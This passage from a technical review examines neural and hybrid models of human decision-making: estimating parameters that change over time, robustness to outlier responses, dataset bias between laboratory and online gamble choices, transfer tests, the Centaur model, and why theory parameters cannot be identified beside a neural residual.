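A person's parameters may also change as she gets tired or loses interest. In *Harnessing the flexibility of neural networks to predict dynamic theoretical parameters*, Ger, Nachmani and colleagues (2024) trained a recurrent network, the t-RNN, to estimate a learner's parameters on every trial. They trained it on 2,000 simulated Q-learners with 1,000 trials each, whose learning rate and choice noise occasionally jumped to new values. The network also predicts the learner's next choice. *Validation and Comparison of Non-Stationary Cognitive Models* (2024) does something similar for the drift diffusion model, with a separate network for each of four accounts of how its parameters change.

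Ger and colleagues tested the t-RNN on 30 new simulated learners, 10 with fixed parameters, 10 with sudden changes and 10 with gradual drift. It predicted their choices better than both a Q-learning model with fixed parameters and a conventional method for tracking drift. Its estimates of choice noise were also significantly more accurate, but its advantage in estimating the learning rate was not significant.

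They then applied it to 101 people, of whom 33 had bipolar disorder, 34 had depression and 34 were healthy. The t-RNN predicted choices better than fixed parameters did for the two patient groups, but not significantly better for the healthy group (p = 0.36). Its estimates of the tendency to repeat the last choice varied about twice as much in the bipolar group as in the healthy group. A network trained directly on the human choices predicted better still, so the theory did not capture every predictable pattern in the choices, even with changing parameters.

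A change in these parameters is harder to interpret. In a second data set, Ger and colleagues looked at 32 occasions on which a person had chosen the better option several times, won, and then switched to the worse one. The estimated η fell from 2.1 to 1.4, meaning noisier choices. The network should respond this way, but the estimate fell because of the switch, so the drop can't explain why the person switched. The person may have been careless, or may have been checking whether the other option was worth choosing. Ger and colleagues allow for both explanations when they find noisier choices in blocks where the two options are nearly equal. They report only point estimates, though a preliminary test with ten separately trained networks gave plausible error bars.

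### When people don't follow the simulated theory

Parameter recovery can only show that the method works for people who behave as the theory says. The proof behind amortized inference has the same limit, because the training loss averages over simulated records. If a real person's record is unlike any of them, training does not determine what the network will return.

Some mismatches are easy to avoid. Rmus and colleagues found that networks trained on long records did poorly on short ones, and that networks trained on a narrow range of parameters made large errors outside it. Training on records of mixed length fixed the first problem. Training on a wide range of parameters, with extra simulations in the most plausible region, worked well for the second.

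Using the wrong theory is a more serious problem. Rmus and colleagues simulated people who reason about whether the better option has changed, then estimated the parameters of a reinforcement learning model from their choices. The estimated choice noise partly reflected how likely these people thought a change was, so a researcher could mistake this belief for carelessness. The conventional method made nearly the same error as the network, so agreement between the two is not evidence that the theory is right.

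Stray responses can also distort a network's estimates. Wu and colleagues found that one added response among 200 did so noticeably for the drift diffusion model. A very fast response, such as an accidental key press, makes the non-decision time look too short and the boundary separation too wide, so the person looks more cautious than she is. With several such responses, the network even returned negative non-decision times. Exact Bayesian inference can have the same weakness, because an outlier contradicts the assumed distribution. In a simpler problem, estimating the average of a normal distribution, Wu and colleagues' network reacted to an outlier exactly as the correct Bayesian formula does.

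Their remedy is to put stray responses in the training data. Each simulated trial had a 10% chance of being a random guess with a response time drawn from a very wide distribution. The best of these networks held up until about 25% of the responses in one condition were stray. On clean data it was 12% to 24% less accurate, depending on the parameter, and for the non-decision time it lost about as much precision as discarding 43% of the choices would.

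Wu and colleagues also tried both networks on an experiment in which three people judged whether patterns were bright or dark, sometimes told to be fast and sometimes to be accurate. People told to hurry should require less evidence. Fast outliers hid this effect in the standard network's estimates from the raw data. The effect did appear in the robust network's estimates, which were nearly the same whether or not the outliers had been removed. But the researcher has to decide in advance what counts as an outlier. Wu and colleagues suspect that many of the slow responses under accuracy instructions reflected genuine hesitation, which a network trained to give less weight to slow responses would partly discount.

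Other methods look for a mismatch without specifying its form. *Amortized Bayesian Mixture Models* (2025) passes the real data through the summary network and measures how far the output is from the outputs for simulated data. If the distance is larger than for nearly all simulated data sets, the theory probably doesn't fit. Researchers can also train a network to identify which of several theories produced a record. Rmus and colleagues' network confused theories less often than a standard likelihood-based criterion did, but the answer from such a network is always one of its candidates, even if all of them are wrong. Ger and colleagues suggest training on simulated people who follow different theories or switch between them.

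Checks of this kind cannot reveal that a theory is wrong if people's choices look like the ones it simulates. Suppose a person values money at face value but weights probabilities by the 1992 curve, which turns 50% into 0.42. Offered a sure $50 or a 50% chance of a prize, she chooses the gamble once the prize reaches $119. A person who takes probabilities at face value and has a utility exponent of 0.80 switches at the same prize, and the two also agree for every other sure amount. If a researcher used only 50% gambles and simulated only people who follow expected utility, the network would probably pass its recovery and calibration tests, and the first person's choices would not look unusual. The network would estimate her exponent at about 0.80, which the researcher would read as a dislike of risk, although she may be misjudging the odds. Gambles with other odds would reveal the difference.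 To give up a sure $5 for a 5% chance of a prize, the first person needs a prize of $38, and the second needs $211.

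## Transfer tests: other people and other tasks

In a transfer test, a researcher fits a model to one group of people or one kind of gamble, then scores it on another without refitting it. New conditions can separate explanations that fit the original data equally well. For example, a researcher who asks only about 50% gambles can't tell whether a person distorts probabilities or has a utility function that flattens, but she can if she varies the odds.

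A transfer test is harder than the usual test on held-out problems, where the test choices come from the same experiment as the training choices and share its quirks. If half the participants were watching television, a model would score better on the held-out problems by predicting the effects of their distraction. A model that had learned what people want should still predict well in a new setting, because a person's taste for money presumably stays the same when she moves from a laboratory to her home, even if her attention doesn't. But passing a transfer test is weaker evidence than failing one, because errors that most people share, such as misjudging small odds, would transfer just as well as shared tastes.

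### From the laboratory to the internet

Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, compared two datasets of choices between gambles of the same format. One came from students in Israel, tested in a laboratory for the 2015 prediction contest, and the other, choices13k, came from online workers. The researchers trained several models on each dataset and scored them on both. The table gives the MSE × 100 on test problems.

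| Model | Trained on | Laboratory problems | Online problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEAST | Laboratory | 0.98 | 2.53 |
| Random forest with psychological inputs | Laboratory | 1.10 | 1.76 |
| Network pretrained on BEAST | Laboratory | 0.53 | 2.77 |
| Random forest with psychological inputs | Online | 1.44 | 1.03 |
| Network without pretraining | Online | 1.94 | 1.30 |
| Network pretrained on BEAST | Online | 1.38 | 1.00 |

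Every model predicts less accurately outside the setting it was trained on. The pretrained network that does best in the laboratory has a typical error of 7 percentage points there and 17 online, where it is the worst of the three laboratory models. The same network scored 0.64 on the test problems from the 2018 contest that had the same format, with choices collected at the same two universities under the same protocol, so new gambles and new students do not explain the larger error online.

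Overfitting is not the main cause either. BEAST has only six parameters, yet its error rises almost as high as the network's. The networks trained on choices13k also predict held-out online problems well, so they learned regular patterns in the online participants' choices. Thomas and colleagues call the problem dataset bias, meaning that the two groups' behavior differed systematically and each model learned the behavior of the group it was trained on.

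Pretraining on BEAST helps a network trained on online data predict choices on the laboratory problems, where it scores 1.94 without pretraining and 1.38 with it (lower is better). Bourgin and colleagues saw almost no benefit from pretraining with the full training data, but they tested only on more choices13k problems. Part of the improvement on the laboratory problems comes from laboratory data, since Erev and colleagues had tuned BEAST on some of the 2015 problems.

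### How the two groups differ

The two collections have few problems in common, so Thomas and colleagues could not compare the groups' choices directly and used each group's network as a proxy. For every problem in choices13k, they calculated the difference between the laboratory and online networks' predictions, then looked for features of the gambles that predicted this difference. In a linear regression, the raw payoffs and probabilities explained 12% of the variance. Adding simple summaries such as the difference in expected value raised this to 49%, and adding the psychological inputs from *Psychological Forest* raised it to 58%.

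The most useful features all measure how much better one option is than the other. When one option is clearly better, the laboratory network predicts that nearly everyone will choose it, while the online network predicts a share closer to 50%.

The clearest cases are gambles in which one option stochastically dominates the other, which means that it offers at least as good a chance of reaching any given amount, and a better chance of reaching some. One example from the paper pairs these two options:

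- A pays $12 with probability 5%, $14 with 5% and $96 with 90%.
- B pays $12 with probability 10%, $90 with 5% and $96 with 85%.

A is better because it has a 95% chance of paying at least $14, against 90% for B, and a 90% chance of paying $96, against 85%, while B never has a better chance of paying at least a given amount. But B is tempting because its middle prize is $90, while A's is $14. In the laboratory, people chose the dominating option 84% to 100% of the time in 95% of such problems. Online, the range was 62% to 97%. A preference for the dominated option is hard to explain by taste, so the online participants were probably making more mistakes.

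Thomas and colleagues also tried SHAP, a standard method that explains a network's output by assigning each input a share of the credit. SHAP gave most of the credit to the six numbers that describe the payoffs and probabilities, and its values did not point in any simple way to dominance or the gap in expected value. The researchers got those two features from earlier work in psychology and economics.

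### Structured decision noise

Their explanation is that the online participants chose much as the students did, but less carefully. To test it, they kept the laboratory network and added two kinds of noise. Let p be the network's forecast for a problem. The model first turns p into log odds, shrinks them by a factor f, and turns the result back into a probability:

p₁ = 1 / (1 + e^(−fL)), where L = log(p / (1 − p))

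It then assumes that a share g of the participants ignore the gambles and guess:

P = (1 − g) p₁ + g/2

In the logistic choice rule, the log odds are η times the difference in value, so for a single person, multiplying the log odds by f is the same as multiplying η by f. Thomas and colleagues used a Bayesian method to estimate f = 0.62 and g = 0.28 from the choices13k training problems. These estimates mean that about 28% of participants guess, and the rest choose as if their η were 38% lower than the students'.

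If the laboratory network predicts that 95% of people will take the better of two gambles, the shrinking step lowers that to 86%, and the guessing then lowers it to 76%. A prediction of 60% ends up at 55%. The combined model can never predict a rate above 86%, however obvious the choice is, because half of the guessers pick the worse option.

Adding these two numbers lowers the laboratory network's error on the online test problems from 2.77 to 1.53. That beats every other model trained on the laboratory data and is close to the 1.30 of a network trained on thousands of online problems. The same noise raises the error on the laboratory problems from 0.53 to 1.43, as expected if the students were more careful.

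This is only partly a transfer test, because the two parameters came from online choices. It shows that a careless version of the laboratory behavior resembles the online behavior, but nobody could have known in advance how careless the online group would be. Varied tastes could also produce rates near 50%. If the online participants differed more in their tastes than a group of students, their choices would cancel out more often, and the average would look noisy even if each person chose carefully. Both collections contain only average choice rates, so the fit can't rule this out. Choices of dominated gambles are the best evidence for noise, because differences in taste don't explain them.

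Thomas and colleagues cite mixed evidence on whether online workers are worse participants. Some studies found more variable behavior among Mechanical Turk workers, but in others these workers passed attention checks more often than students in a laboratory did. Payment may also matter, since the students earned about 45 shekels on average, far more than the online workers.

### Inattention that looks like taste

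Some participants in choices13k were guessing, and a network trained to predict the dataset's choice rates learns those guesses along with the choices that reflect preferences. This is an advantage when forecasting the choices of similar participants, but a problem when someone uses the model to infer preferences.

The utility function of a differentiable decision theory shows how this can happen. Suppose that 28% of people guess, and that everyone else values money at face value and follows the logistic rule with η = 0.05. An option worth $20 more than its alternative then gets 67% of the choices, and an option worth $100 more gets 86%. A model that has the logistic rule but no term for guessing can fit these rates only if the second advantage is about 2.6 times as large as the first in utility, instead of five times, so it learns a utility function that flattens as amounts grow. A reader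 would mistake this for risk aversion.

It is unclear how much of this happened in the actual curves. Peterson and colleagues gave dominated gambles a separate, fixed error rate in their mixture of theories, so the utility curves have to account for fewer errors. But that rate also comes from choices13k, and the laboratory data suggest it would be too high for attentive people. Their check with new participants used Prolific, another online platform, so it could not reveal a gap between online workers and students. The left and right rules in Seror's model also suggest a good deal of inattention in choices13k.

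### BEAST-GB in new experimental contexts

Plonsky and colleagues report better transfer results for BEAST-GB, the boosted trees that receive BEAST's forecast as an input. In the 2025 journal version of their paper, BEAST-GB predicted choices in experimental contexts it was not trained on more accurately than direct empirical generalization, which uses the behavior observed in one context as the forecast for another.

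A model can predict choices in a new setting better than a small sample of people's choices from that setting, partly because choice rates in a small group vary by chance, sometimes by more than a good model's entire error. A model trained on many problems averages out this variation, so it can predict better even if it has learned nothing about what makes the new setting different. The result is still useful to anyone who needs a forecast for a new setting, because the obvious alternative is to collect a small sample there, but it is weaker evidence that the model has found stable preferences.

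### When economic theories transfer better

Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, asked whether theories generally transfer better than flexible algorithms. They collected data on 44 groups of people from 14 papers, and 30 of the groups came from a single study of 30 countries. Each participant had stated the guaranteed amount they valued as much as a gamble with two outcomes.

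The comparison included expected utility with one parameter, cumulative prospect theory with four, and two black-box algorithms, a random forest and kernel regression. The kernel regression predicts a gamble's value mostly from the values of similar gambles. Within a single group, the black boxes predicted held-out answers slightly better in 38 of the 44 groups. On average, the error of prospect theory was 1.06 times that of the random forest, and the error of expected utility was 1.21 times that of the random forest. The ratio was 1.12 for a model that valued money at face value and had a single parameter for weighting probabilities, so the weighting curve matters more in these data than the utility curve.

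Next, they trained each method on one group and tested it on another. They divided its error by the lowest error that any of the methods achieved when fitted directly to the new group, so a score of 1 would mean that the method predicted as well as the best of those fits. Prospect theory and the random forest were equally good in their best cases, but the random forest was far worse in its bad ones. The middle 90% of scores ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest.

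These ranges also serve as forecasts for groups that nobody has studied yet. With 44 groups, there are 44 × 43 = 1,892 ways to choose one for training and another for testing, and a 45th group would raise the number to 1,980. If the new group comes from the same source as the others, each of the 1,980 pairs is equally likely to be the one a forecaster faces. At least 95% of the 1,892 known pairs lie at or below the observed 95th percentile, so the new pair does too with a probability of at least 0.95 × 1,892/1,980, or about 91%. The same reasoning applies to the lower end, so the whole range contains the new pair with a probability of at least 81%. This guarantee holds even if the theory or the algorithm is wrong.

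Andrews and colleagues found that differences between people were not the main reason flexible methods transferred poorly, although the usual explanation is that such methods learn the peculiarities of the people they are trained on. In the study of 30 countries, 29 groups valued the same 27 gambles, and the last group valued 23 of them. Among these groups, the ranges of transfer error were indistinguishable for all the methods. People in different countries gave different answers, but that hurt prospect theory as much as it hurt the random forest.

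The black boxes predict less accurately than the theories when the gambles change. Suppose a group values a 50% chance of $10 at $3. Expected utility can fit this exactly, and so can a decision tree that predicts $3 for every gamble. In a new group that values the same gamble at $4, both are off by $1. But suppose people value a different gamble, which pays $20 with probability 10% and $10 otherwise, at $11. Expected utility predicts just under $11 because it specifies how prizes and probabilities combine, while the tree still predicts $3.

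The real data show the same pattern. In three of the groups, the experimenters had varied the probabilities but kept the prizes fixed. When Andrews and colleagues trained the methods on one of these groups, the random forest's error was on average about 5.5 times that of prospect theory, compared with about 1.4 times for the other training groups. The gap also narrowed when they trained on three groups instead of one.

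This fits the transfer results between the laboratory data and choices13k, where the gambles came from the same family but people behaved differently. The predictions of a six-parameter theory worsened about as much as a network's. So a theory helps a model predict choices between new gambles, but it helps little when the people behave differently.

Andrews and colleagues tested no hybrids, but their explanation suggests how well different hybrid designs might transfer. Researchers can pretrain a network on a theory's choices for synthetic gambles of every kind it is likely to be tested on, including kinds with no human data. Neural prospect theory keeps the theory's rule for combining payoffs and probabilities, but its learned utility curve could take any shape beyond the largest payoff in the training data.

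The success of prospect theory is only moderately encouraging for a program that has to infer what people want. It means that the theory's four parameters describe something regular about people's choices, including in groups whose data were not used to fit them. But what transfers includes the probability weighting curve, and researchers disagree about whether that curve describes a preference or a mistake.

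### Centaur

Centaur, by contrast, has no theory of choice built in. Marcel Binz and his team made it by fine-tuning a language model on Psych-101, a collection of trial-by-trial records of more than 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. The experiments range from risk-taking and reward learning to moral dilemmas, according to *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think*, a page from Helmholtz Munich, the German research center behind the project. The researchers transcribed each experiment into ordinary language, so the same model can predict what a participant did next in a gamble, a slot machine task or a dilemma.

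*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), the *Nature* paper that introduced Centaur, reports tests on experiments that differ to varying degrees from the training data. Some gave a familiar task a new cover story, such as replacing a choice among slot machines with a choice among cafés. Others changed the structure of the task or came from an entirely new domain. The new settings included tasks about learning categories, learning from rewards and making a long sequence of decisions. Centaur predicted behavior well in all of them, while smaller models and language models without the fine-tuning did so only in some.

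Hybrids built on BEAST or prospect theory cannot be run on most of these tests, because their inputs are the payoffs and probabilities of two gambles. But psychologists rarely design experiments from scratch, so a task missing from Psych-101 may still closely resemble one that was included. The underlying language model's original training text may also have described similar experiments. Good predictions on a new experiment can therefore come from knowledge about people, from knowledge about psychology papers, or from both.

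It is also unclear what such a model responds to, since the fine-tuned language model in Xie's simulations barely reacted to changes in the rewards that drove the players' choices. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* found that size does not limit accuracy on familiar experiments, so any advantage of a model as large as Centaur would have to appear on unseen ones. A good score there would be more convincing if the researchers also changed the payoffs or instructions and showed that the model's predictions changed as people's choices do.

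Dataset bias also applies to Centaur, which is trained to predict whatever participants did, including their guesses and slips. Thomas and colleagues started from a network trained on laboratory data, so they could use two extra parameters to add carelessness or leave it out. Centaur has no separate parameter for carelessness, so researchers can't remove carelessness from its predictions in the same way.

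Binz's team used Centaur to improve a readable theory rather than treating it as a theory in its own right. They did this with a version of scientific regret minimization that they carried out by hand before automating the cycle. In an experiment on choosing between two products with expert ratings, the language model DeepSeek-R1 proposed that people switch between two simple rules, one based on the number of positive ratings and the other on the most reliable expert. The team looked for choices that Centaur predicted correctly and this strategy got wrong. In these problems, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert recommended it. The team concluded that people switch less strictly than DeepSeek-R1 had proposed, and replaced the switch with a weighted average of the two rules. The revised model predicts these choices as well as Centaur does,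 and its weights show how much people rely on each rule.

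## Mathematical results: recovering a theory's parameters beside a neural residual

The weights in the theory that Binz's team revised are informative because no other part of the model can compensate for changes in them. When a theory is combined with a neural residual, the residual can offset a change in any of the theory's parameters. A short proof shows that the distorted coefficients in Sifringer and colleagues' simulations, where the logit and the network shared variables, were not an accident of training. Statisticians who work with computer simulations knew about this problem long before anyone combined a neural network with prospect theory.

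### Why more data don't help

Suppose a hybrid gives option x the value

V(x) = f(x; θ) + r(x)

where f is the theory, θ is its parameter and r is a residual that can take any shape. Now pick any other parameter θ′ and define a new residual:

r′(x) = r(x) + f(x; θ) − f(x; θ′)

The new pair gives f(x; θ′) + r′(x) = V(x) for every x. Choice probabilities depend only on V, so they are the same for both versions, and choice data cannot distinguish the two.

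The commuter whose coefficients were −0.4 per dollar and −0.05 per minute has a value of time of $7.50 an hour. A model with a price coefficient of −0.6 and a network that adds 0.2 per dollar predicts exactly the same trips, but its coefficients imply $5 an hour. Even a positive price coefficient, which would mean she prefers higher prices, would fit if the network subtracted enough per dollar. Two parameter values θ and θ′ can fit equally well whenever the network can learn the difference between f(x; θ) and f(x; θ′), which here is a linear function of price.

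Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, introduced the same structure for scientific simulators, such as a model of how radioactive material spreads after a nuclear accident. Their method estimates a simulator's unknown parameters together with a discrepancy function for the simulator's errors. They model the discrepancy as a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over curves that usually favors smooth ones. Tuo and Wu (2015), in *A theoretical framework for calibration in computer models*, point out that the parameters would remain undetermined even if a researcher knew both the real process and the simulator exactly.

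O'Hagan (2016), in *UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models*, illustrates the problem with a machine that turns effort x into work. The theory predicts βx, where the true β is 0.65, but friction reduces the output to 0.65x/(1 + 0.05x). Fitting the theory alone to unlimited data gives 0.605 if x runs from 0.1 to 2, and 0.529 if it runs from 2 to 6. With 91 observations on the second range, the estimate is 0.528 with a standard error of 0.007, more than 15 standard errors below the true value. Adding a Gaussian process makes the uncertainty much wider, and more data no longer make the estimate worse, but the estimate still misses 0.65.

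The hybrid predicts outputs much better than it estimates parameters. With data on efforts up to 4, O'Hagan's model predicts the output at an effort of 1.5 well, and the prediction improves with more data. At an effort of 6, outside that range, the prediction is still acceptable, but more data from the same range don't improve it, and predictions get worse at higher efforts. Tuo and Wu (2017), in *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model*, also found that the method predicts reliably despite unstable parameter estimates. Good predictions on held-out choices are therefore not evidence that a hybrid has recovered the right θ.

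### What a penalty on the residual decides

The usual response is to make the residual as small as possible. Yin, Le Guen and colleagues (2020) do this for hybrid models of physical systems in *Augmenting Physical Models with Deep Networks for Complex Dynamics Forecasting*. Among all the splits that fit the data, they choose the one with the smallest residual. They note that the network could otherwise capture all the motion and leave nothing for the physical model to explain.

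A simple example shows what this rule does. Let x be how much more one option pays than another, in hundreds of dollars, and suppose that the strength of a person's preference is

V(x) = x + 0.5x³

The theory is θx, where θ is her sensitivity to money, so the residual is x + 0.5x³ − θx. Its average square is smallest when

θ = 1 + 0.5 × (average of x⁴) / (average of x²)

If the researcher's questions are spread evenly from −a to a, the average of x² is a²/3 and the average of x⁴ is a⁴/5, so θ = 1 + 0.3a². For the same person, questions from −1 to 1 give a unique θ of 1.3, and questions from −2 to 2 give a unique θ of 2.2.

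The two researchers would also disagree about the theory's mistakes. At x = 1 the true value is 1.5. The first researcher's theory predicts 1.3, so her residual adds 0.2. The second researcher's theory predicts 2.2, so his residual subtracts 0.7. She would conclude that people care more about a $100 difference than the theory implies, and he would conclude that they care less.

Weakening the penalty doesn't change the estimate of θ unless the penalty is removed entirely. Suppose training minimizes the squared misfit plus μ times the squared residual. For any θ, the best residual is the gap between V(x) and θx, divided by 1 + μ, and the minimized total is then μ/(1 + μ) times the squared gap. Because μ/(1 + μ) doesn't depend on θ, every positive μ gives 1.3 on the first range, while at μ = 0 every θ fits equally well. The strength of the penalty changes only how much of the gap the model treats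 as noise. The split between noise and residual can also be hard to estimate. According to *Computer code validation via mixture model estimation* (2026), more noise with a smaller discrepancy often fits finite data about as well as less noise with a larger one.

Yin and colleagues prove that making the residual as small as possible gives a unique split between theory and residual if, for any true function, exactly one member of the theory's family is nearest to it. This condition holds for closed convex families, such as all the lines θx. It may fail for other families, just as every point on a circle is equally far from the center. The power curves x^α of prospect theory are not a convex family, since the average of √x and x is not a power of x, so the result for convex families doesn't apply to them.

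In one of Yin and colleagues' tests, the data came from a pendulum with friction, and the theory left friction out. The hybrid recovered the pendulum's natural period more accurately than the theory alone, probably because friction hardly resembles the theory's own term. The theory's force depends on the sine of the angle φ, while friction depends on the speed. The average product of sin φ and the speed over a time T is (cos φ(0) − cos φ(T))/T, which shrinks toward zero as T grows. The smallest-residual rule therefore assigns nearly all of the friction to the network. In the money example, x and x³ have a correlation of 0.92, so the rule assigns much of the cubic term to the theory.

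The size of the residual can also be used to measure how incomplete a theory is, much as Wang and colleagues used their mixing weight. For the pendulum, *Deep learning for spatio-temporal forecasting* (2022) reports a residual of 8.5 beside the complete theory, compared with 132 and 623 beside two incomplete ones. Residual sizes are comparable only on the same data. In the money example, the typical residual is 0.08 on the first range and 0.60 on the second, so the same theory looks about eight times as incomplete when the stakes double.

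### Different ways to measure size

The rule also depends on how the penalty measures the residual's size. If the penalty applies to the residual's slope instead of its height, the estimate becomes 1 + 0.5a², which is 1.5 on the first range and 3 on the second.

Tuo and Wu prove that, as data accumulate, the estimate from a simplified version of Kennedy and O'Hagan's method approaches the θ whose discrepancy is smallest by a measure that penalizes rapid changes. This θ can differ greatly from the one that predicts best. Tuo and Wu also compared three candidate simulators at 11 points. The first two had large, smooth errors, while the third had a sine-wave error that was smaller at every point. The method's misfit scores were, in order, 12.6, 57.9 and 17,979, so it ranked the first simulator best and the third, which was the most accurate, last.

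A neural residual's architecture, learning rate and stopping time probably make some functions easier to learn than others. Nobody writes these biases down, so two teams with the same theory and data could report different values of θ without knowing why.

### Remedies and what they assume

The table applies several rules to the money example.

| Rule for the residual | θ for questions from −1 to 1 | θ for questions from −2 to 2 |
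|---|---|---|
| None | Any number | Any number |
| Smallest average square | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| Smallest average squared slope | 1.5 | 3 |
| Fit the theory first, then freeze it | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| Orthogonal to the theory | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| Never falls as x rises | 1 or less | 1 or less |
| Flat at x = 0 | 1 | 1 |

The second, fourth and fifth rules agree because they are the same rule in this example. Fitting the theory first by least squares minimizes the average squared gap between V and θx, and this gap is the residual that the network then has to learn.

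Orthogonality means that the residual, multiplied by the slope of the theory with respect to θ, averages zero over the questions:

average of r(x) × ∂f/∂θ = 0

Here ∂f/∂θ is x. *General Bayesian L2 calibration of mathematical models* (2021) derives this condition from least squares, and warns that it can also hold at values of θ that are not the best fit. This is a risk for nonlinear theories such as prospect theory. An ordinary Gaussian process doesn't satisfy the condition automatically, but *Calibration of inexact computer models with heteroscedastic errors* (2019) describes a version by Matthew Plumlee that does.

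The same correction works for neural networks. *Semi-Structured Distributional Regression* (2020) removes from the network's last hidden layer everything that a linear function of the theory's variables could produce, and proves that this makes the linear effects identifiable. *A New PHO-rmula for Improved Performance of Semi-Structured Networks* (2023) applies the correction after training. Suppose training on the first range leaves θ at 0.4, with a network that computes 0.6x + 0.5x³. The best straight line through the network's output has a slope of 0.9. Moving that line into the theory raises θ to 1.3 without changing the predictions. In one example from *A Functional Extension of Semi-Structured Networks* (2024), a deep network had absorbed almost all of the linear part, and the true pattern of the readable weights appeared only after the correction.

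All of these versions assume that any part of behavior the theory can fit should be attributed to the theory. Suppose the cubic term in the example comes from a rush of excitement about large sums that the person would rather ignore. Orthogonality still adds part of that term to her estimated sensitivity to money, 0.3 on the first range and 1.2 on the second. Orthogonality makes θ reproducible for anyone who asks the same questions, but a program that acted on θ would treat part of her excitement as something she wants.

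**Separate inputs.** Sifringer and colleagues' design gives the theory and the network different variables, and a proof shows why it works. Suppose two versions of the model make the same predictions:

θx + r(q) = θ′x + r′(q) for all x and q

Then (θ − θ′)x = r′(q) − r(q). If x changes while q stays the same, the left side changes unless θ = θ′, but the right side can't. So the data have to include cases where x varies while q does not. *Neural Network Augmented Physics Models for Systems with Partially Unknown Dynamics* (2019), which models a slider-crank mechanism, similarly warns that the network's influence has to be sufficiently uncorrelated with the physical parameters, or the network can take over their role.

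The design also assumes that the theory has the right formula for x and that x and q don't interact. If V(x) is x + 0.5x³ and the network never receives x, the estimate is again 1.3 or 2.2. Separate inputs are hard to arrange for gambles, because the theory uses payoffs and probabilities, and whatever it leaves out depends on them too. A network could still receive the trial number or an option's position on the screen, and might then capture tiredness or a habit of clicking on the left without affecting the utility function.

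**Limits on shape.** If the residual can never fall as x rises, its slope, 1 + 1.5x² − θ, can't be negative anywhere. The slope is smallest at x = 0, so θ can be at most 1. This rules out both 1.3 and 2.2 but allows every value up to 1. If the residual must also be flat at x = 0, θ is exactly 1 on both ranges. Flatness at x = 0 is the only rule in the table that gives a single value of θ regardless of the questions asked, because it gives θ a meaning outside the model, as the person's sensitivity to very small amounts.

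O'Hagan used limits of this kind for his machine. Friction should hardly affect output at low effort and should reduce it more and more as effort rises, so he required the discrepancy and its slope to be zero at x = 0, and the slope to be negative at 0.5 and 1.5. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014) studied the same example and found that their analysis recovered the true parameter only when it included realistic prior assumptions about the discrepancy. To make such assumptions, psychologists would need to know about as much about what prospect theory leaves out as engineers know about friction. They might assume, for example, that the theory works perfectly for small stakes, but the choices in the experiment of Erev and colleagues suggest that it doesn't.

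Loman and Baker (2025), in *Functional and parametric identifiability for universal differential equations*, give more encouraging results. They replaced single parts of models of chemical reactions, gene activity and epidemics with networks of at most 12 units, and fitted them to simulated data. Requiring a learned function to only rise or only fall could make it much easier to recover. Replacing a formula with a network often, though not always, made the other parameters only slightly harder to estimate. These networks have less freedom than a residual that adds directly to the prediction, because each has a fixed place inside an equation and outputs a reaction rate that can't be negative.

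Their two checks would also work for hybrid models of choice. The first, called a profile likelihood, fixes the parameter at one value after another and refits everything else, including the network, each time. If the fit hardly changes, the data don't determine the parameter. The profile for θ beside a free residual would be flat. For the second check, they trained the model from 100 to 200 random starting points and compared the functions it learned. Large differences show that the data don't determine the function, but agreement is weaker evidence that they do, because training may reach the same solution every time even if the data allow others.

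**Chosen experiments.** A researcher can also choose questions for which the theory should be nearly right. For example, fitting the theory alone to questions from −0.1 to 0.1 gives 1.003 for the person's sensitivity to small amounts. But the narrower range makes the estimate less precise. Suppose the person answers 1,000 questions and the answers are typically off by 0.5. With questions from −1 to 1, the estimate has a standard error of only 0.03 but is too high by 0.3. With questions from −0.1 to 0.1, the error from the formula is negligible, but the standard error is 0.27, and reducing it to 0.03 would take a hundred times as many answers.

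Recording more than one kind of response may also help. *Variational Calibration of Computer Models* (2018) cites work in which modeling several outputs of a simulator together made its parameters easier to identify. In choice experiments, response times could serve as the additional output, as they did when Eckstein and colleagues used them to check their memory component. The theory would then have to predict response times as well as choices, and prospect theory doesn't predict response times.

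### The trade-off inside prospect theory

Prospect theory has a similar problem even without a network. A gamble with a single prize x and probability p has the value

V = w(p) u(x)

Raising the weighting curve w and the utility curve u to the same positive power k changes a gamble's value from V = w(p)u(x) to V^k. Because V^k increases with V, the ranking of such gambles stays the same. A sure amount has p = 1 and its weight is still 1, so every cash equivalent stays the same too.

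The table shows three people. The first has the 1992 median curves for gains, and the other two have the same curves raised to a power. The last column uses the cumulative version of the theory.

| Utility of x | Weight of 5% | Weight of 50% | Value of a 5% chance of $100 | Value of a 50% chance of $100 | Value of a 50% chance of $100, otherwise $50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x^0.88 | 0.13 | 0.42 | $10 | $37 | $71 |
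| x (k = 1.14) | 0.10 | 0.37 | $10 | $37 | $69 |
| x^1.76 (k = 2) | 0.02 | 0.18 | $10 | $37 | $61 |

The first person overweights small probabilities and the third underweights them, but both would make the same choice between any two single-prize gambles. A program that corrected misjudged odds would push the two people in opposite directions.

A second prize breaks the tie, because raising each curve to a power can change how sums of two products rank. The first two people still differ by only $2, which is small next to the variation in people's answers when Tversky and Kahneman repeated their questions. Telling them apart would take many gambles with several prizes, or gambles that are unusually sensitive to the difference.

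A fixed formula can hide the ambiguity. The 1992 weighting curve has one parameter, and raising the curve to a power gives a shape that no other parameter value can produce, so a fit to single-prize gambles still gives a single estimate. Wang and colleagues' weighting curve always gives a probability of about 37% a weight of about 37%, which also determines the power. In both cases the estimate comes from the formula rather than from the choices. A network that learns the curves freely doesn't have this constraint.

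The assumed noise rule can also separate the curves. For a choice between a 5% chance of $100 and a sure $5, the logistic rule predicts that the first and third people in the table both take the gamble 59% of the time if η is 0.1 for the first and about 0.009 for the third. At ten times the stakes, it predicts that the first person takes the gamble 93% of the time and the third almost always. Observed choice rates at both stakes would therefore favor one set of curves, provided that the rule is right and η stays constant.

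Suppose that choices depend instead on the ratio of the values:

P(first gamble) = V₁^η / (V₁^η + V₂^η)

Raising the values to the power k and dividing η by k leaves every probability unchanged, so with this rule even unlimited choices between single-prize gambles can't determine the power. The data alone may not show which rule is right, because a wrong rule can fit just as well if the curves are also wrong.

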